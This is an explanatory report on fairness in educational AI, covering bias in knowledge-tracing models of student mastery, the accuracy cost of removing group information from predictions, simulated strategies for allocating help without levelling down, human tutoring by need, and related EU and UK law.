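The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If poorer students practise less because they share a computer, a better model will do little for them. If the software misjudges them, developers can change the data, the model, or the rule that turns an estimate into a decision, such as whether to offer a hint. Schools can also add help from people. *FairAIED*, a survey of fairness in educational AI (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), warns that it can be hard to achieve both fairness and accuracy.

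### More data on each student

Reweighting poorer students' records did not close the accuracy gap on Eedi, perhaps because it adds no new information about them. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* adds information by combining a student's answers with her conversations in the program. The model gives more weight to what she wrote when she has answered only a few questions, and more to her answers as they accumulate. It had a higher AUC than a model that used answers alone, and its accuracy was more even across cohorts of students. But the method needs detailed conversation records, and a student who is still learning the language of instruction may write very little.

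### Allowing for quick mistakes

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) treats all wrong answers alike, whether they took five seconds or five minutes. In *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Barrett, Day and Gal found that BKT was biased by gender and eligibility for income support, and they think this is probably because it ignores answer speed. They report that a version that accounts for speed was significantly fairer and performed as well as the original.

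*An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Day, 2023), a student project at the University of Edinburgh, describes the method and its results on Eedi data from 12- and 13-year-olds. Among students whose poverty status was known, poorer students gave 32% of the answers that took less than a minute and 23% of the slower ones. The accuracy gap between them and other students was also wider on the quick answers. Day suspects that poorer students rush because they have less time and more interruptions at home, but did not test this.

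The new version changes the slip rate, the probability that a student who knows a skill still gets a question wrong. It multiplies the usual rate by 2.5 for answers that took less than a minute, by 1.5 for one to two minutes, and by 0.5 for more than two. Suppose the program estimates a 90% chance that Rosa knows a skill, with a guess rate of 0.2 and a usual slip rate of 0.15. After a wrong answer, standard BKT lowers the estimate to 63%, before the learning step. The new version lowers it to 81% if she answered in under a minute, and to 46% if she took more than two.

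Nobody can observe mastery directly, so Day counted a student as having mastered a topic if she had ever answered 3, 5 or 10 questions in a row correctly. The table shows how much higher the average estimate was for better-off students than for poorer students who had met the same standard. It also gives the average squared error of the estimates for all students:

| Correct answers in a row | Advantage, standard BKT | Advantage, new version | Error, standard BKT | Error, new version |
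|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 0.227 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 13% | 6% | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 0.195 | 0.242 |

Speed may not explain the whole improvement. The new version also replaces standard BKT's separate parameters for each topic with one set of averages, and Day says this change alone increased both fairness and accuracy. The new estimates are also more generous overall, which is why the error rises under the strictest standard.

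Higher estimates of a student's knowledge end practice sooner. If Rosa answered quickly because she was guessing, the new version will wrongly discount her mistake and may stop her practice too early. Standard BKT would give her extra exercises, which is probably the lesser harm. Neither study tested whether students learned more with the new version.

### Removing group information from a model

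Developers can also try to hide students' backgrounds from the model. Leaving out the poverty label is not enough, because a student's answers also contain clues to her background. A neural network summarises each student's record as a list of numbers. Developers can find the combination of these numbers that best separates poorer students from others, and subtract it. If this works completely, the model predicts the same average success for both groups.

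This differs from the accuracy gap that adversarial training failed to close on Eedi. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still correctly predict that one will get fewer questions right.

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, worked out what it costs to make the average predictions equal. In their data, the groups differed in how much they knew, so the numbers that revealed a student's group were largely the same ones that revealed her knowledge. Removing the first therefore removed much of the second. If a model cannot use the group label, the smallest possible increase in its error, compared with the best model, is

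$$\text{minimum extra error} = \frac{p_0\,p_1\,\Delta^2}{R^2}$$

- $p_1$ is the share of students who belong to the group in question, and $p_0$ is the share who do not.
- $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' average predictions in the best model.
- $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that a student's record explains. At 0, the record reveals nothing about her group, and at 1, it identifies the group with certainty.

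The error here is the average squared difference between prediction and result. When the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the Brier score. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the student is right and 0.64 if she is wrong, so lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose 25% of students are poor, their average prediction is 0.071 (7.1 percentage points) lower than other students', and $R^2$ is 0.10. The minimum cost is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.071² / 0.10, or about 0.0095.

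Closing the gap loses this much accuracy because the model can only estimate each student's probability $q$ of being poor from her record. The correction that loses the least accuracy adds $(\Delta/R^2)(q-p_1)$ to each prediction, taking $\Delta$ as a positive number. Here that is $0.71 \times (q-0.25)$. A student with an estimated 45% chance of being poor gets 14 points added to her prediction, whether or not she is poor, and a student with a 10% chance loses 11 points. The typical prediction has to move by about 10 points to close an average gap of 7. If the model could use the label, it could shift each group directly and lose only a tenth as much accuracy.

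The cost grows with the square of the gap removed, so removing half of the gap has a cost of about 0.0024, a quarter of the cost of removing all of it. The cost is never more than that of giving every student the same prediction.

For some groups, the gap can be removed with little loss of predictive performance. On data from Britain's Open University, the predicted gap was 0.029 by disability and 0.024 by gender, but removing the disability gap reduced performance eight times as much (0.0185 against 0.0023). The combination of numbers that indicated a student's gender had little to do with her predicted results, so removing it did little harm to the predictions.

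### What removal cost on Eedi and ASSISTments

Hounzinhin and colleagues trained deep knowledge tracing networks to predict the next answers of Eedi pupils whose poverty status was known, about a quarter of whom were poor. In classes that were not in the training data, poorer pupils answered 8.2 percentage points fewer questions correctly than others. The networks never saw the poverty label and predicted a gap of 4.8 points. The researchers then tried four ways of removing the predicted gap:

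| Method | Predicted gap remaining | Fall in AUC | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove group information from the network's internal state | 61% | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Do so separately for each skill | 43% | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| Retrain the network with a penalty for unequal averages | 3% | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| Correct the final predictions | 3% | 0.077 | 0.021 |

The first two methods involved little trade-off because they removed only part of the gap. The network also uses the skill tested by the next question, and poorer pupils tend to get questions on different skills, so the difference returned in the final prediction.

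Correcting the final predictions worked but lowered AUC from 0.719 to 0.642. This loss is large compared with the difference found in the audit by Dang and colleagues, where the models' AUC was only about 0.02 lower for poorer Eedi students than for others. On a smaller set of pupils, raising the number of past answers from 25 to 100 increased AUC from 0.711 to 0.746. However, the better model also predicted more of the gap, and removing the gap lowered AUC by about 0.035 instead of 0.031.

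A developer can estimate this cost in advance. Hounzinhin and colleagues divided the Eedi classes into three sets in five different ways. Each time, they fitted the correction on one set, estimated its cost on the second and measured the actual cost on the third. The estimates ranged from 0.018 to 0.023, and the measured costs from 0.017 to 0.027. Each measured cost fell within the range of uncertainty around its estimate, but these ranges were one to two times as wide as the cost itself, so the estimates give only its order of magnitude. In one of the five tests, the correction overshot and reversed about a fifth of the predicted gap.

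The ASSISTments data had no suitable demographic label, so the researchers divided schools into higher- and lower-performing groups. The procedure flagged the estimate as unreliable in all five tests because the model could not identify the groups at new schools. In one test, applying the correction despite this warning would have raised the Brier score by 0.26, more than the total score of 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Limiting the corrected predictions to between 0 and 1 would have reduced the increase to 0.16, which is still very large.

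Another experiment used simpler models that tracked a student's recent success rate from step to step. With group information removed, the Eedi model predicted almost no difference between poorer and other pupils, although the observed gap was 8.5 points. Removing group information reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random combinations of features, so the loss did not come merely from making the model smaller.

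The researchers also tried removing only the effect of a student's group on how she develops, leaving her current state unchanged. This kept next-step predictions accurate, but the model then forecast a gap of 0.7 points by the end of the sequence instead of 8.5.

### How a hidden gap could affect teaching

If one group answers fewer questions correctly, a model that predicts equal averages must be wrong about at least one group. In the example with a 7.1-point gap, the correction raises poorer students' predictions by 5.3 points on average and lowers other students' by 1.8. The resulting overestimate for poorer students is more than twice the 2.1 points that an earlier audit found for weak readers in MATHia.

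Hounzinhin and colleagues describe how this could affect three common decisions. Suppose Rosa's predicted chance of answering the next question correctly is 50%, and her record suggests a 45% chance that she is poor. The correction raises her predicted chance of answering correctly to 64%.

- **Help.** A program that offers a hint when the predicted chance is below 60% would have offered her one, but now it does not.
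- **Difficulty.** A program that looks for questions with a predicted chance of about 65% will choose this one, though it is too hard for her.
- **Practice.** If the program overestimates her mastery in the same way, she will reach the threshold and stop practising too early.

A Brier score that is 0.02 higher is a bigger problem than it may look, because these errors go mostly in one direction for each group, while ordinary prediction errors partly cancel out. Students who are behind would tend to get less support than they need.

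There is still a case for equal predictions. Faulty graders and wordy questions can make the recorded gap larger than the real one, and a model that reproduces the recorded gap counts measurement error as a lack of knowledge. Low predictions can also be self-fulfilling if they lead to easier work. And if predictions determine who may take an advanced course, equal average predictions could give both groups more similar access.

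Hounzinhin and colleagues measured the extra error against recorded answers. If those answers are biased, some of what they count as error may bring the model closer to what students know. But equal averages are correct only if the groups know the same amount, and nobody can tell from the records alone how much of a gap is real. Fixing the grader or rewording the questions would be safer.

### Narrowing a gap without levelling down

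Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping the predictions accurate and addressing fairness in the decisions instead. The danger is levelling down, where a gap narrows because one group does worse.

Suppose two groups of equal size each get 10 hours of a tutor's time, and every hour raises a group's average score by 1 point. Moving 2 hours from the group ahead to the group behind narrows the gap by 4 points, but 2 of those points come from lowering the score of the group ahead. Narrowing the gap by 4 points without lowering either group's score would mean paying for 4 more hours. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove a more general version for a single step. If help has the same positive effect on both groups, redistributing a fixed amount of it cannot narrow the predicted gap without lowering one group's predicted knowledge.

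They then tested several strategies on 150 simulated students over 25 steps. Half of the students belonged to a disadvantaged group, which lost a little knowledge at every step. At each step, a program decided how much help to give each student.

The program's goal had a large effect on the gap. When the goal was to raise average knowledge using as few resources as possible, the disadvantaged group ended at 0.41 and the other group at 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing group information from the model did not change this result, provided the total amount of help stayed the same.

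A second goal also penalised a separate measure of disparity for each student. With this goal, removal lowered average knowledge from 0.79 to 0.74 and widened the gap between the groups from 0.29 to 0.42, even with equal help.

Another strategy required the program to plan for no gap in the disparity measure. This narrowed the disparity gap in all 24 settings where the groups differed, but in 23 of them it also lowered one group's knowledge. In the main setting, the gap in knowledge itself, which matters more than the disparity measure, grew from 0.19 to 0.98, almost the whole scale.

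To prevent levelling down, the researchers required that neither group's predicted average knowledge fall below what it would have been under the normal plan. With this rule, the program narrowed the knowledge gap by 0.10 to 0.18, depending on how large the disadvantage was, by raising the group that was behind. Neither group lost knowledge, but this took 9–14% more help. Without this rule, the program narrowed the gap about as much with no extra help, but the group that was ahead lost 0.05 to 0.09.

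Giving the extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as the complicated planning in two of the three settings. In the third, where the disadvantage was largest, it worked better, narrowing the gap by 0.24 instead of 0.15. The improvement seems to come from the extra help, and the complicated planning added little. A minimum level is still a useful check on a program with a fixed budget, but it protects only each group's average, so individual students can still lose out.

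The researchers built the simulator themselves, and its only kind of help raises knowledge at the same rate for everyone, whereas real hints may help some students more than others. No real student used any of these strategies. Their only evidence on decisions from real students comes from past records of 30 randomised experiments. The researchers used these records to check whether choosing better between two existing versions of a task would have narrowed the completion gap between students with different past results. The estimated change was half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. This analysis did not test minimum levels or extra help.

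A program must know who belongs to a group before it can set a minimum level for that group or give it extra help. Most Eedi pupils have no poverty label, so many poor pupils there might get no extra help. Hounzinhin and colleagues advise schools to document where labels come from, let families correct them, and report results for unlabelled students.

### Assigning human tutors by need

A school can avoid this problem by giving extra help to students with low scores, whatever their background, but this will miss under-served students with good marks. Gurung and colleagues studied video tutors who followed such a policy. The tutors approached IXL users below the median, while the others had to ask for help.

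Before the tutors arrived, the lower-scoring half of students grew 1.1 times as fast on the MAP test as national norms predicted, and the upper half 1.7 times as fast. With tutors, the lower half grew 1.8 times as fast as predicted and the upper half 1.5 times. This shift in favour of the lower half was significant, which suggests that the policy helped to narrow the gap. But no students continued with the software alone in the spring, so we can't rule out that the lower half would have caught up somewhat without tutors.

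Gurung and colleagues also compared students just below the median, whom tutors approached, with students just above it. These students had nearly the same scores, so a sharp difference in growth would probably be due to the kind of tutoring. The researchers found no significant difference, which they take as a sign that the median was a suitable dividing line. But the estimate was very uncertain, so the study may have been too small to detect one. The apparently larger benefit for students far below the median was not statistically significant in this analysis either (p = 0.247).

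Both halves spent more time on IXL and became proficient in more skills, but the upper half's lead grew from about 3 skills to between 5 and 6. Someone who looked only at IXL's records would therefore conclude that the policy had increased inequality, but the independent test results suggest the opposite.

The main cost is tutors' time. A tutor who approached students looked after about four per session, while a tutor who responded to requests could help about ten. A class of 28 would need about five tutors if they approached half the students and the other half asked for help, compared with seven if tutors approached everyone. Using university students as tutors costs less than using teachers, but still far more than changing a model.

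Other tutoring arrangements can also reduce the cost. Gurung and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which students who alternated daily between a human tutor and software gained 0.23 SD over a year compared with ordinary schooling. This is close to the 0.26 SD found in a separate trial of daily human tutoring, and the alternating arrangement cost about 30% less. Remote tutoring did less well in a smaller trial by Ready and colleagues, with an average gain of 0.05 SD. Students who attended as recommended gained 0.26 SD, but like the heavy users in the software studies, they may have been unusually motivated.

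### Who has to check?

Hounzinhin and colleagues note that AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes or steer the learning process are high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires risk management, data governance, human oversight and documentation for such systems. These requirements cover how companies build and supervise a system, but they do not set a maximum gap between groups.

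The duties for this category of high-risk system do not take effect until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A system that meets the official standards will be presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

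Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers characteristics such as age and gender, but Day points out that it does not cover economic standing. It therefore does not directly protect a pupil if a program serves her badly because she is poor. Baker, Hawn and Lee propose that governments make companies publish checks for bias, which would fill part of this gap if the checks had to include poverty.

The law can also limit the remedies. EU data protection law makes health information, including information about disability, harder to use by treating it as a special category. Hounzinhin and colleagues note that some jurisdictions restrict the use of protected characteristics in decisions about individuals, while others require targeted support for disadvantaged students. A program that uses group labels to give extra help could therefore be required in one jurisdiction and illegal in another.
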